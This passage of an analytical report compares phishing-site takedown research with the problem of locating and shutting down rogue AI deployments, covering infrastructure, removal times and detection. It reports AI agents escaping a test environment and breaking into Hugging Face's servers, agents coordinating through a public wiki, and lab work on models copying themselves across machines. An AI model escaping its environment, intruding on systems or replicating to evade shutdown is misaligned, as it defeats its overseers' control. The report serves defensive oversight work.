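# What Phishing Takedown Records Reveal About Shutting Down Rogue AI Deployments

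## What a takedown removes, and what a rogue AI deployment is made of

A takedown is the removal of a website, server or account by a company that controls part of the infrastructure it runs on. Banks have relied on takedowns since the early 2000s to fight phishing sites, web pages that imitate a trusted organisation to collect passwords or payment details. The bank usually has no control over the machine that hosts the fake page, so it writes to someone who does and asks them to remove the page.

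AI systems now raise the same problem. If a company, a government or a victim wanted a particular AI system stopped, how long would it take to find and remove it, and who would do the removing? "Rogue AI deployment" here means any running AI system that its developer or host would want stopped, or that the law would require to be stopped, whether a person is misusing it or it is acting without anyone's approval. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses the term more narrowly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that some researchers object to the word "rogue" because they think it treats software as a person, when the agents in recent incidents were following human instructions. The dispute matters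 little for a takedown, since a hosting company can disconnect a machine without settling why the program on it misbehaved.

There are few removals of AI systems to learn from. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little work on what to do once a system is already operating outside human control. When Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, proposed ways of detecting such systems in June 2026, they had no confirmed case to test them on. (The next month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.)

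The record on phishing is enormous by comparison. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, traced 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 practitioners who had removed about 1.3 million websites between them, though firms count removals in different ways. The record is also relevant because anyone trying to remove an AI system from the open internet would face much the same conditions. Phishers replace what they lose, and the companies that could stop them often have no dealings with one another.

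### One phishing site, from purchase to removal

A fraudster who wants to put a copy of a bank's login page online needs an address for it. A registrar, a company that sells domain names, will supply one for as little as a dollar. The registrar records the name with a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com or .top. Computers find one another by IP address, a number that identifies a machine on the network, and the domain name system (DNS) holds the record that links the domain name to that number.

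The page also needs a machine to host it. Phishers can rent one from a hosting provider or use the small amounts of web space that some providers give away, but many break into someone else's server instead. One takedown company told Hutchings and colleagues that about 80% of phishing sites were on hacked sites, with the rest split evenly between free and paid hosting. Lim and colleagues counted domain names instead, using data from 2021 to 2024, and judged that attackers had registered 66.1% of them for phishing. The two figures are partly compatible, because a fraudster can point a purchased name at a hacked machine. In each case, the machine's provider connects to the rest of the internet through a larger upstream network.

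Spam emails then carry the link to potential victims. Those who fall for it enter their details, which the page typically forwards to a webmail account. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked several thousand phishing sites twice an hour and found the pages entirely static, so any change meant somebody had removed or replaced the page.

Removal starts when some recipients report the same emails to the bank or to a service such as PhishTank that collects reports. Somebody opens the link and confirms the fraud. The address goes onto blocklists used by browsers and spam filters, and the bank or a firm it has hired sends a notice to the hosting provider, the registrar or both. Most notices are requests without a court order, and the provider can act on them because fraud breaches its terms of service. Where the domain itself is the problem,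 SSAC's *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021), written by a committee that advises on the security of the domain name system, assigns responsibility first to the registrar, then to the registry if the registrar refuses or does not answer.

Each of these companies can remove only its own piece.

| Who acts | What stops | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Browser makers and spam filters, using a blocklist | Visits from people whose software uses the list | The site, still online |
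| Hosting provider, or the owner of a hacked machine | The page on that machine | The domain name, which the fraudster can point elsewhere |
| Registrar or registry | The domain name and everything that depends on it, including email | The page, which a new domain name can make reachable again |
| Upstream network | The connection of every customer of that hosting provider | The provider's machines, which may reconnect through another network |

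None of these actions affects the fraudster's own copy of the page or the passwords already collected. But one successful action by the host or the registrar is enough to take an ordinary phishing site offline. Half of the ordinary sites Moore and Clayton studied were gone within about 20 hours of PhishTank first learning of them.

### The parts of an AI deployment

An AI deployment has more parts, and a different company may supply each one.

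A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored as files. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download these files. One such model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, takes up about 119 gigabytes, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access through a model endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns the model's output. A company can close its endpoint, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if a released model can run on an unmonitored cluster of machines, preventing people from using it could become effectively impossible.

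A model's weights need computing hardware to run, chiefly specialised processors called GPUs. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and that some designs need seventy-two or more. Smaller models need far fewer. Air and colleagues ran theirs on one or two data-centre GPUs, at rental prices between $1 and $8 an hour.

A model on its own only answers requests. The agent program lets it act by breaking a goal into steps, sending each step to the model, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, and keeping a memory of what has happened so far. This program can run on an ordinary laptop if the model runs elsewhere. Where the model runs matters a great deal for shutdown, as *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) shows in its account of how agents copy themselves. Copying an agent built on an open-weight model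 means moving the weights as well as the program. An agent built on a closed model can multiply much faster because only the program and its configuration need copying, but every copy still sends its requests to the same company.

To act beyond its own machine, an agent needs accounts and credentials, such as a key for the model endpoint, a login at a cloud provider, and perhaps an email address. Revoking them can disable an agent even while its program is still running. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* in September 2026 that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a "kill switch" for business agents that halts the agent and then blocks the credentials it relies on.

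Agents that work together may also have a control channel, a route by which they receive instructions or share information. It can be simple. Ortutay reports that in one incident OpenAI disclosed, its agents used a public wiki as a message board. The wiki's operator could have deleted the page, which would have cut the agents off from one another but left them running. A single agent with its instructions stored locally may not need a control channel.

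Somebody also has to pay for the model's output. Bollinger and colleagues estimate this cost at around $75 a day for a very active agent, which means there is a bill, a payment method and a company with a reason to check both. They caution that an agent outside human control might not pay honestly and could use someone else's computing power.

### Four kinds of deployment, and who could switch each one off

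"Shutting down a rogue AI" can describe several different jobs, depending on how these parts fit together and who owns them. SSAC's rule for domain abuse carries over well. If the abuser bought the resource, its supplier is usually best placed to act, but if the abuser broke into it, the rightful owner or the owner's provider should act. The rule works for the first two of the following kinds and begins to fail at the third.

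1. **A misused account at a company that hosts the model.** A customer uses a commercial model for fraud, say, or for breaking into computers. The company holds the weights and runs the hardware, so it can refuse a request, end a session or close the account without asking anyone. The customer keeps the agent program and can try to open another account, there or at a competitor.

2. **A hijacked endpoint.** Someone uses a model endpoint without its owner's permission, through stolen credentials or because the owner never set up access controls. The owner can change the credentials or close the opening. So can the cloud provider or model company that supplies the service, by suspending it. The owner is often paying for the thief's use and has every reason to cooperate, once aware of it.

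3. **A model or agent self-hosted by a willing operator.** The operator has downloaded an open-weight model, runs it by choice and will not respond to a polite request. If the hardware is rented, the hosting provider can switch it off. If the operator owns it, no company in the chain supplies the model as a service, and Bollinger and colleagues point out that no third party can see what the agent is doing. An internet provider could cut the connection, which would end the agent's reach but leave the model running. Beyond that, somebody with legal authority has to find the machine and seize it.

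4. **An agent running without anyone's approval, possibly copying itself.** If it runs on its developer's own machines, the developer can stop it. OpenAI now tells its staff to pause an agent that its monitoring flags as dangerous unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. If it has spread to other people's machines, each owner or hosting provider can remove only the copy in front of them. A model company could still stop every copy that depends on its endpoint.

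Self-hosted deployments have many models to draw on. Bollinger and colleagues cite a count of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories offering open-weight models with altered safety training, and 43.1 million downloads of those models. Not every download leads to a deployment, and most people who downloaded them have probably done nothing that anyone would want stopped. But there is no list of where the copies run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats finding the hardware as a separate task that could prove impossible. It rates shutdown as fairly straightforward inside data centres and much harder across personal computers.

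Evidence on the unapproved kind has changed quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. METR judged that agents inside the leading AI companies in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. In May, Air and colleagues showed in a laboratory that models could copy themselves across a series of other people's machines without renting anything, and warned that a spreading population of copies would have "no single off switch". Their target machines were deliberately vulnerable, and few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, so the result does not show that such an agent could spread widely today. But it does show that identity checks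 at cloud providers block only one way for an agent to get computing power.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before anyone relaxes the containment. Removing a phishing site is containment. Banks can accept that because a saved web page does nothing by itself, but a saved copy of an agent may be able to resume work as soon as a person or another agent restarts it.

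### Three differences from phishing

A phishing site earns nothing unless strangers can open it, so the fraudster has to advertise the address, and some of the people who receive it will report it. An AI agent, however, can work through outgoing connections alone. When the model also runs locally, the traces that reach an outsider are "close to zero", in the words of Bollinger and colleagues. A hijacked endpoint falls between the two because it has to accept requests, but only from whoever hijacked it. Agents that send email or attack other systems are visible to the people they contact or attack. Still, a phishing lifetime measured from the first report leaves out the time before anyone noticed the site, and the same measure could miss most of a quiet AI deployment's life.

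The need for computing power helps defenders. A static page fits on free web space or a hacked home computer, so a phisher can replace one cheaply. A large model needs expensive processors that comparatively few companies rent out, and moving it means transferring a lot of data. The advantage is smaller for smaller models, and it disappears for an agent program that calls a model on somebody else's endpoint. It is unclear how much less capable small models are. One engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models on consumer machines costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". Yet Air and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model, which they say is small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card, did as well on their self-copying test as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. This measurement covers one narrow task, but it suggests that defenders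 should not count on hardware to confine every dangerous system to a data centre.

The last difference is that a phishing site is plainly illegitimate. A bank's login page at an address that the bank does not own has no innocent explanation, and a reviewer can see that in a minute. Phishing is also explicitly covered by the contract between registrars and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. According to slides from ISPCP (2025), a group representing internet providers within ICANN, the contract defines DNS abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these. An AI deployment falls under that definition only if it is also doing one of the listed things. To a hosting provider, a rented machine serving a model looks like those of thousands of lawful customers. A hijacked endpoint is the easiest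 case, because the owner can say that nobody had permission to use it. For a self-hosted agent, the evidence lies in what the agent does, often on systems that the hosting provider cannot see. SSAC notes that providers treat every complaint as an allegation until somebody supplies proof. A screenshot is often enough proof for a phishing page, but it would prove very little about an agent.

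## How long phishing sites stay online

In early 2007, Moore and Clayton studied whether banks' removal requests were working fast enough to matter. PhishTank recorded when a site was first reported to it, but not exactly when the site came down. Its software also wrongly classified dead sites as live when a host had replaced the fake login page with generic advertising.

They therefore built a monitor that checked each page twice an hour, which gave removal times accurate to about half an hour. The monitor counted a missing or changed page as a removal. If the machine hosting the page did not respond, the monitor kept trying for at least 48 hours so that an ordinary outage would not be counted as a takedown.

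Over eight weeks, Moore and Clayton gathered 15,030 reports of ordinary phishing sites, excluding those of one large gang whose sites worked differently. Many reports were duplicates, so they treated two reports as the same site if they involved the same domain and bank and arrived within two days of each other. They also left out sites that were already dead at the first check, since a dead address might never have been a phishing site. That left 1,695 sites.

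The phishing sites stayed online for a mean of 61.69 hours after PhishTank first reported them, but the median was only 19.52 hours. More than half (57%) were gone within a day, while 28% lasted more than two days and one stayed up for over seventeen weeks. Sites that appeared just before weekends were no more likely to last than others, although defenders had suspected that phishers launched then because system administrators were away.

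### Why a few sites last so long

The mean is three times the median because a few very old sites pull it up. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. They attribute this to removal depending on several independent conditions. Somebody has to detect the site, and removal also depends on whether the hosting provider has dealt with phishing before and whether the bank has a working relationship with the police where the machine is.

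Conditions like these produce a lognormal distribution if each one multiplies the delay. Suppose an experienced host would remove a page in ten hours. If an inexperienced host takes three times as long, and a notice in the wrong language doubles the time again, the page lasts 60 hours. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. For most sites some steps go well and others badly, but for a few every step goes badly and the delays compound.

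Moore and Clayton inferred this mechanism from the shape of the data and did not time the individual steps. But the same type of curve also fitted the lifetimes of the large gang's domain names, which registrars had to remove, and its machines, which internet providers had to remove. This makes it less likely that the habits of one group of companies produced the shape.

In the fit, the natural logarithm of a site's lifetime in hours follows a bell curve with a mean of 3.011 and a standard deviation of 1.467. A week is 168 hours, which has a logarithm of 5.124. This is 2.113 above the mean, or 1.44 standard deviations, so the fit implies that about 7.5% of sites survive a week. The same calculation for 30 days gives about 0.75%. The table applies the fit to 1,000 sites. For comparison, the last column assumes that every site has the same chance of removal in every hour, set so that half are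 gone after about 20 hours, as in the fit.

| Time since the first report | Sites left, lognormal fit | Sites left, constant chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 455 | 441 |
| 2 days | 279 | 194 |
| 1 week | 75 | 3 |
| 30 days | 7 or 8 | 0 |

These figures are calculated from the fit, but they are close to the real counts for the first two days, when 43% and then 28% of the sites were still online.

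The fit also implies that old sites are hard to take down. A site that has already lasted a week has about a 37% chance of lasting a second one, whereas a newly reported site has a 7.5% chance of lasting its first. Something has usually gone wrong by then, perhaps because nobody has told the right company or the company has ignored the notice. The 7.5% of sites that outlast a week account for about half of all the hours that phishing sites spend online, so a takedown firm could have an excellent median takedown time and still leave half of the exposure untouched.

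Whether AI removals would follow the same pattern depends on who has to act. If a customer misuses an account at the company that hosts the model, that company can stop the misuse itself and few things have to go right, so removal times should vary less. Stopping a self-hosted agent on rented machines is more like taking down a phishing site. Somebody has to notice the agent, trace it to a provider and persuade that provider to act, using evidence that is much harder to interpret than a fake login page. If those delays also multiply, most such agents could be gone within days while a few run for months.

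### Later measurements, from five hours to four months

In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009), Moore, Clayton and Stern studied sites that first appeared in the last week of September 2008. They combined PhishTank with four other sources of reports and found that sites stayed online for a median of 18 hours and a mean of 52, nearly the same as in 2007.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) repeated the half-hourly checks on a far larger scale in *7 Days Later*. Their 286,237 phishing addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Measured from when an address appeared in APWG's feed, the median lifetime was 5.46 hours and the mean was 54.04 hours. The longest was 38.43 days.

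Lee and colleagues report the mean to two decimal places, but it is less certain than that. They also give separate averages for sites that Google's blocklist caught and sites that it missed, and these combine to about 40 hours. Still, this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the median and the mean.

The available figures do not show whether phishing site removal has become faster or slower. Removal was almost four times faster in the 2025 figures than in the 2007 figures, but other figures suggest the opposite trend. The security company Kaspersky began following 5,307 phishing pages in July and August 2021. A quarter were inactive after 13 hours and half after 94 hours, according to Global Security Mag's *Powerful but short-lived*. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, reports that the company measured each page's age from the start of its own monitoring, which lasted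 30 days. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) found that about 31% of the addresses people had posted publicly as warnings were still active after a week. Each group drew on a different source of reports, and some sources may contain sites that are easier to remove.

Some evidence suggests that the share of phishing sites lasting more than four and a half days has hardly changed. In Lee and colleagues' data, 16% of the sites that Google's blocklist caught and 11% of those it missed lasted that long, compared with about 13% in the 2007 fit. If the comparison holds despite the different feeds, defenders have become much faster at shutting down the easy sites but have not improved on the difficult ones.

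Domain names last longer than pages. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. The average was 23 days for squatted names, which imitate a brand through a misspelling or similar trick. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) covers scam text messages that people in the UK forwarded to their mobile network between March and July 2024. The 5,854 domain names in those messages had a median lifetime of 118 days.

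| Study | What they followed | Start | End | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | Sites | First report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | 19.5 hours | 61.7 hours |
| Moore and colleagues | Sites | Earliest report from any of five sources | Page gone or changed | 18 hours | 52 hours |
| Kaspersky, in Global Security Mag | Pages | Start of monitoring | Page inactive | 94 hours | Not given |
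| Lee and colleagues | Web addresses | Listing by APWG | Three failed checks in a row | 5.5 hours | 54 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Domain names | Detection by a blocklist | Name leaves the registry's list | Not given | 11.5 days |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Domain names | First sighting of the name | Last sighting of the name in use | 118 days | Not given |

### Why the numbers differ

Most of the gap between hours and months comes from the choice of end point. A hosting provider can delete a page while its domain name still exists. Lim and colleagues measured to the day a name last appeared in the zone file, the registry's list of active names, which can be long after the fake page has gone. Their overall average is also hard to interpret because it includes domains belonging to hacked businesses, which normally keep their domains after cleaning up their websites.

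Agarwal and colleagues relied on passive DNS, an archive of the IP addresses to which names have pointed. A name can keep pointing to a machine that no longer serves anything harmful, or it can lapse and be registered again. One name in their data, uk-delivery.com, first appeared in 2014 and has probably been registered several times since. The 118 days therefore measure how long scammers' names remain in use, and reveal very little about how long a scam page stays up. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study of text-message phishing, by Nahapetyan and others, that found a median of about half an hour and an average of twelve days.

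The longer figures still matter to defenders because whoever controls a working domain name can put the page back on another machine, where the old link will still reach it. An AI deployment has the same two layers. A provider may switch off the machine an agent runs on within hours, but the agent's accounts, keys and stored files may remain usable for months. Anyone reporting a removal time for an agent would need to say which of these was removed.

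Measured lifetimes also depend on the starting point. The 2009 study used an archive of spam to find when the first email advertising each of 396 ordinary sites was sent, by which time the site was presumably working. Counting from that email instead of the first report raised the median lifetime from 18 to 30 hours and the mean from 52 to 134, so more than half of the mean lifetime came before the first report. These sites were about a tenth of the week's total, and larger spam campaigns were more likely to appear in the archive, so the correction may be different for other sites.

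Leaving out sites that went down early makes the typical lifetime look longer than it was. Of the 4,084 ordinary sites reported during that week in 2008, the monitor reached only 3,227 before they went down, so about a fifth were never timed. Measuring from the first report has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Some phishing sites go offline without a takedown. Lee and colleagues examined 90,356 phishing domains that had stopped working. Of these, 67% no longer led to any machine, and for another 27% the machine answered but the page was missing. They note that phishers remove some pages themselves. A short lifetime may therefore mean that the phisher had finished, in which case it does not show how fast a defender could have removed a site that the phisher wanted to keep online.

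The rule for declaring a site dead also matters. Lee and colleagues stopped checking after three failures in a row, about 90 minutes, while Moore and Clayton waited two days. About 3% of the addresses later came back. That error is small for phishing pages but could be large for agents, because a 90-minute rule would count an agent as removed even if its operator had only paused it overnight or later restarted it from a saved copy.

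Lee and colleagues also report that pages which kept changing their appearance survived longer. Pages with more than 100 visual changes had a median lifetime of about 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for pages with a single change. The researchers conclude that altering a page helps it evade detection. That may be true, but much of the difference would appear even if changing the page had no effect. A monitor that checks every half hour needs about 50 hours to record 100 changes, so a page that went offline sooner could not have entered the group with more than 100.

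### When the harm happens

If everyone who falls for a phishing site does so on the first day, the site does little further damage by staying online for a month. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined when victims arrive. Many phishing pages load logos or other files from the real company's servers, or send victims to the real website after they enter their details, and the company can see those requests. Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company to analyze a year of them, from October 2018 to September 2019.

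On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit to a phishing page and the last victim's visit. The page appeared in a list of known attacks about nine hours after the first visit. Of the victims whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud, 62.73% had already visited by then. Browser warnings began to help once a page was listed, and two hours after detection, the pages were less than half as effective as before.

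The method covered only about 39% of the phishing hostnames known to have targeted the company. Oest and colleagues also limited their analysis to the week before and the week after each report, which keeps very long attacks from inflating the average.

The spam data from 2008 show a similar early rush. Moore and colleagues found that phishers sent 53% of the email for ordinary sites on the first day of a campaign. Only 3% went out more than a day after defenders had detected the site. If a takedown takes 20 hours from the first report, most of the email has gone out by then, and most of the victims have probably visited the site.

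Removing a phishing site late still prevents some harm, because people keep visiting it. Using visitor statistics that some hacked servers had left public, Moore and Clayton estimated about 18 victims for a site removed within a day and 8 more for each further day online. The estimate is rough because the daily figures come from only 20 sites and vary a great deal. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority was still collecting responses after a month and a half.

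If victims arrive at a constant rate for as long as a site is up, the lognormal fit implies that removing every site within a week would prevent about 6 of the roughly 32 victims of an average site, or nearly a fifth. Defenders would need to act sooner against only one site in thirteen, and could remove the rest at their current speed. For many sites, though, the constant rate will overstate how many victims arrive after the first week, and so how many would be spared.

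The results from Oest and colleagues make a stronger case for pursuing the sites that stay online. When they grouped the pages by domain, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of visits by people they could link to a customer account. The largest attack ran for 259 days on a single hacked domain and drew 145,306 such visits. If those visits came at a steady rate, closing the site after a month would have prevented nearly nine-tenths of them. Eleven of the twenty largest attacks lasted ten days or more.

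But the tenth largest drew 49,627 visits in a single day. No realistic takedown would have come in time to prevent most of those. Defenders can't easily tell the two types apart on the first day, so they need both a fast response to every site and someone to go back for any still online a week later.

The passwords already collected need a separate response. In the same data, fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the victim's visit. That delay gives a bank time to protect the account, even if the phishing page is already gone. Oest and colleagues reported tens of thousands of visits to the company so it could protect the accounts. For many victims, securing the account in those five days would have helped more than a faster takedown.

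AI deployments will differ in how their harm builds up. A thief using a hijacked endpoint runs up the owner's bill for as long as the access lasts, so even a late shutdown saves money. An agent that is breaking into other systems may do its worst damage in the first few hours, as with the largest one-day phishing attack. The phishing figures include nothing comparable to agents that copy themselves. A phishing page is usually less dangerous after a week than on its first day, but by then a self-copying agent may have spread to machines that taking down the original will not affect.

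### The missing record for AI

No comparable series of removal times appears to exist for AI endpoints or self-hosted agents. The public record consists of a few incidents and some internal targets. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged agents sets a deadline for its employees but does not measure how long such agents run in practice, and it applies only where OpenAI is in control.

A few well-documented incidents are not enough to estimate the risk of a rogue AI deployment lasting months, because long survivors are rare. Under the 2007 fit, there is an 86% chance that none of 20 phishing sites would last a month. The first 20 AI removals could likewise all be quick even if some later deployments went on to last months. The sample would also be biased, because it would leave out deployments that nobody found.

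Moore and Clayton's method would work for some endpoints but not others. Anyone can check whether a phishing page is still online. Researchers could check an endpoint that accepts requests from anyone in much the same way, although each test request would use computing power that someone else pays for. An endpoint that requires a key will reject a researcher's requests whether or not a thief is still using it. An agent that only makes outgoing connections has no address to check.

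The logs of companies that host models and rent out machines should show when an account was first active, when a complaint arrived and when access ended, which is more than Moore and Clayton had for any phishing site. To be useful, published figures would have to include the share of deployments still running after a week and after a month, as well as the median lifetime. They would also have to count an operator's return under a new account as a continuation of the same deployment, when the company can tell it is the same operator.

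## Finding a deployment before anyone can remove it

In the late 2000s, takedown companies thought they got phishing sites removed within a few hours, but Moore and Clayton kept measuring average lifetimes of a few days. Clayton explained the gap in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog run by Cambridge security researchers. The companies were quick to deal with the sites they knew about, but were unaware of thousands more.

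A bank typically hired one company to remove the sites that imitated it. Each company built or bought its own list of phishing addresses and kept it from competitors. If company B found a fake page for one of company A's clients, it took no action because it had no contract with that bank, and company A didn't act because it didn't know about the page. Moore and Clayton received both companies' lists, along with several others, so they could measure how long a page stayed online when the company responsible for removing it didn't know it existed.

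In six months of data, sites the responsible company never heard of lasted about five days longer on average, and those it learned of late lasted about two days longer.

### The cost of not knowing

In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, Moore and Clayton (2008) break down the 7,106 ordinary phishing sites that imitated company A's clients in the last three months of 2007. They measure each site's lifetime from its first report on any list.

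| Who knew of the site | Sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only company A | 2,267 | 13.1 hours | 0 hours |
| Company A first, others later | 395 | 38.8 hours | 13.7 hours |
| Others first, company A later | 2,225 | 51.1 hours | 18.2 hours |
| Only others | 2,219 | 112.2 hours | 20.1 hours |

Company A never learned of 31% of the sites it was supposed to remove, and it learned of another 31% an average of 41 hours late. (A median of zero means that at least half of the sites in that row were already down at the first check.)

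The rows are not perfectly comparable, because a page that disappears within an hour has little time to reach a second list. The sites known only to company A would therefore look short-lived even if company A were slow. Grouping the sites by who found them first is safer, because that doesn't depend on how long a page stays up afterward. The mean lifetime is about 17 hours for the sites company A found first and about 82 hours for those somebody else found first.

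The medians differ much less than the means. Half of the sites that company A never heard of were gone within about 20 hours anyway. Clayton calls it somewhat of a mystery that anyone removes such sites, and his best guess is that people report them directly to internet providers. When nobody does, a site can stay up for weeks, which raises the mean.

*Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton and Moore, 2008) partly tests whether the sites that company A missed were simply on slower hosts. It compares sites that imitated a single company, sorted by type of host. On free web space, the sites that the company knew about lasted a mean of 4.3 hours and the others 114.7 hours. On hacked machines, the means were 3.5 and 103.8 hours. The type of host made hardly any difference, but the sites that the company didn't know about lasted more than 25 times as long as those it did. A long-lived page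 also has more chances to come to the company's attention, which would tend to make the known sites the longer-lived ones. But the figures cover only 588 sites and one company, which evidently removed pages very quickly once it knew of them.

Company B missed far fewer of the phishing sites that targeted its clients, about 5%. This may be partly because its clients were smaller, since the share of missed sites rose with the number of attacks on a bank. One of company A's client banks was targeted by 2,368 sites over the full study, and company A never learned of 1,215 of them. Those sites stayed up for a mean of 254 hours, more than ten days.

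Moore and Clayton wanted the companies to share their lists, as antivirus firms had shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s. They estimated that not sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, based on a rough count of victims per day and an assumed loss of $572 per victim. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, one of the firms in the business, objected in a comment on Light Blue Touchpaper that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment. He argued that if the best firms had to give their lists to weaker competitors, they would leave the market and banks would end up with worse protection. His objection is about who would pay for detection under a sharing rule and does not refute the measured delays. Moore and Clayton suggested a club of companies that share with one another but keep out newcomers who contribute nothing.

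Phishers were still advertising many of the missed sites. According to Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), they were sending fresh spam for 75% of the sites that had survived a week and around 60% of those that had survived a month. Strangers were receiving the links, but that information wasn't reaching the company with the takedown contract.

### How defenders find phishing sites

A few heavy contributors do most of the public reporting and checking of phishing sites. Between February and September 2007, PhishTank received 176,366 addresses. Two anti-phishing organisations sent in 71% of them, and 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes on whether a page was phishing. Voting took 46 hours on average, with a median of 15. A commercial company received the same ordinary sites at about the same time, but its employees checked reports immediately and confirmed the sites 16 hours sooner on average. Moore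 and Clayton found that only half of the 11,315 ordinary sites that PhishTank or the company listed were on both lists.

An email provider's spam filter can flag an unfamiliar link arriving in thousands of inboxes before anyone complains. The provider can then block the messages and pass the link's address on.

Defenders can start earlier still, because a phisher who buys a domain must do so before sending the emails. Many registries release a copy of their zone file once a day, but certificate logs can reveal new domains sooner. Websites need a digital certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) searched these logs from November 2023 to January 2024 for names missing from the latest zone files. Of the names it found, it detected half within 45 minutes of registration.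 But the logs gave early notice of only 42% of newly registered domains, since the rest did not get a certificate straight away. A new name is also weak evidence of phishing, because most new domains belong to people doing nothing wrong.

Some domains are registered and removed between two daily zone files. Sommese and colleagues confirmed 42,358 of these over the three months, and more than half lasted less than six hours. The ten blocklists they checked flagged only 5% of them, and 94% of those listings came after the domain had been removed. Anyone who calculates phishing lifetimes from such blocklists will therefore miss many of the shortest. The true number of short-lived domains is higher, because the certificate method misses some. It found only 99 of the 334 such domains in the records of the .nl (Dutch) registry.

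These domains are often short-lived because the registrar is good at detecting abuse. Two large registrars told Sommese and colleagues that, with few exceptions, they remove domains this early because of abuse, a suspended account or credit card fraud. A registrar can spot a stolen card within hours, before any outsider has seen a phishing page. But other registrars aren't told, so the same fraudster can start again with one of them. Verisign, which runs .com, once offered a feed of changes to the .com zone, updated every few minutes, but ended it over concerns that spammers would misuse the data. Sommese and colleagues want registries to offer this kind of feed again, but only to vetted users.

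### What would give an AI deployment away

The company that runs a model can best see how people use it, because it can examine the requests and the account and payment method behind them. A provider that only rents out the hardware knows who pays, how hard the GPUs are working and where the traffic goes, but usually not what the model is doing. As with domains, a stolen card or a false identity would be much better evidence than heavy GPU use.

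The obvious sign of a hijacked endpoint is an unexplained charge on the owner's bill, which will appear sooner or later if the owner pays for each request. If the model runs on the owner's own machine, the only signs may be a busy processor and a higher electricity bill.

Many server owners don't seem to check for signs of intruders. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on a scan by the security company Rapid7, which on 10 November 2026 examined 7,675 open servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models contained signs of access by strangers. Some entries had names such as "zzvitals-beacon", apparently left to mark servers that would accept commands. A few of these markers dated from June and were still there in November, although the owners could have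 found them by listing the installed models. Companies with monitoring staff can also miss warnings, as happened in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models.

Rapid7's traces show that strangers had access to the servers, but not what they did next. Somebody who uses a model that is already installed adds nothing to the server's list of models, and an intruder can delete an entry. The scan found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud service. If the owner had logged in to that service, a stranger could have used the owner's account without having to break in. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it could not tell how many owners had logged in.

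An agent that attacks other systems leaves traces there too. The victim's logs record the address the connection came from, which can be traced to a network operator and then to a customer. That customer may be innocent if the agent sent its traffic through somebody else's machine. If the harm is a piece of text, such as a scam email, the victim can't tell from it which model wrote it, or whether a model did.

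Defenders can also set out decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral disguised as badly configured model servers in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were available or which version was running. A decoy could catch an agent looking for free computing power, though an agent that already has a model to run on has no reason to visit. Even when an agent does visit, its requests may look just like those from a criminal's script or a researcher's scanner.

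### What internet scans find

Scanners send a short request to a huge number of internet addresses and record which ones answer like a model server. Ollama has attracted most of the attention because it is popular and easy to recognise. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it does not ask for a password.

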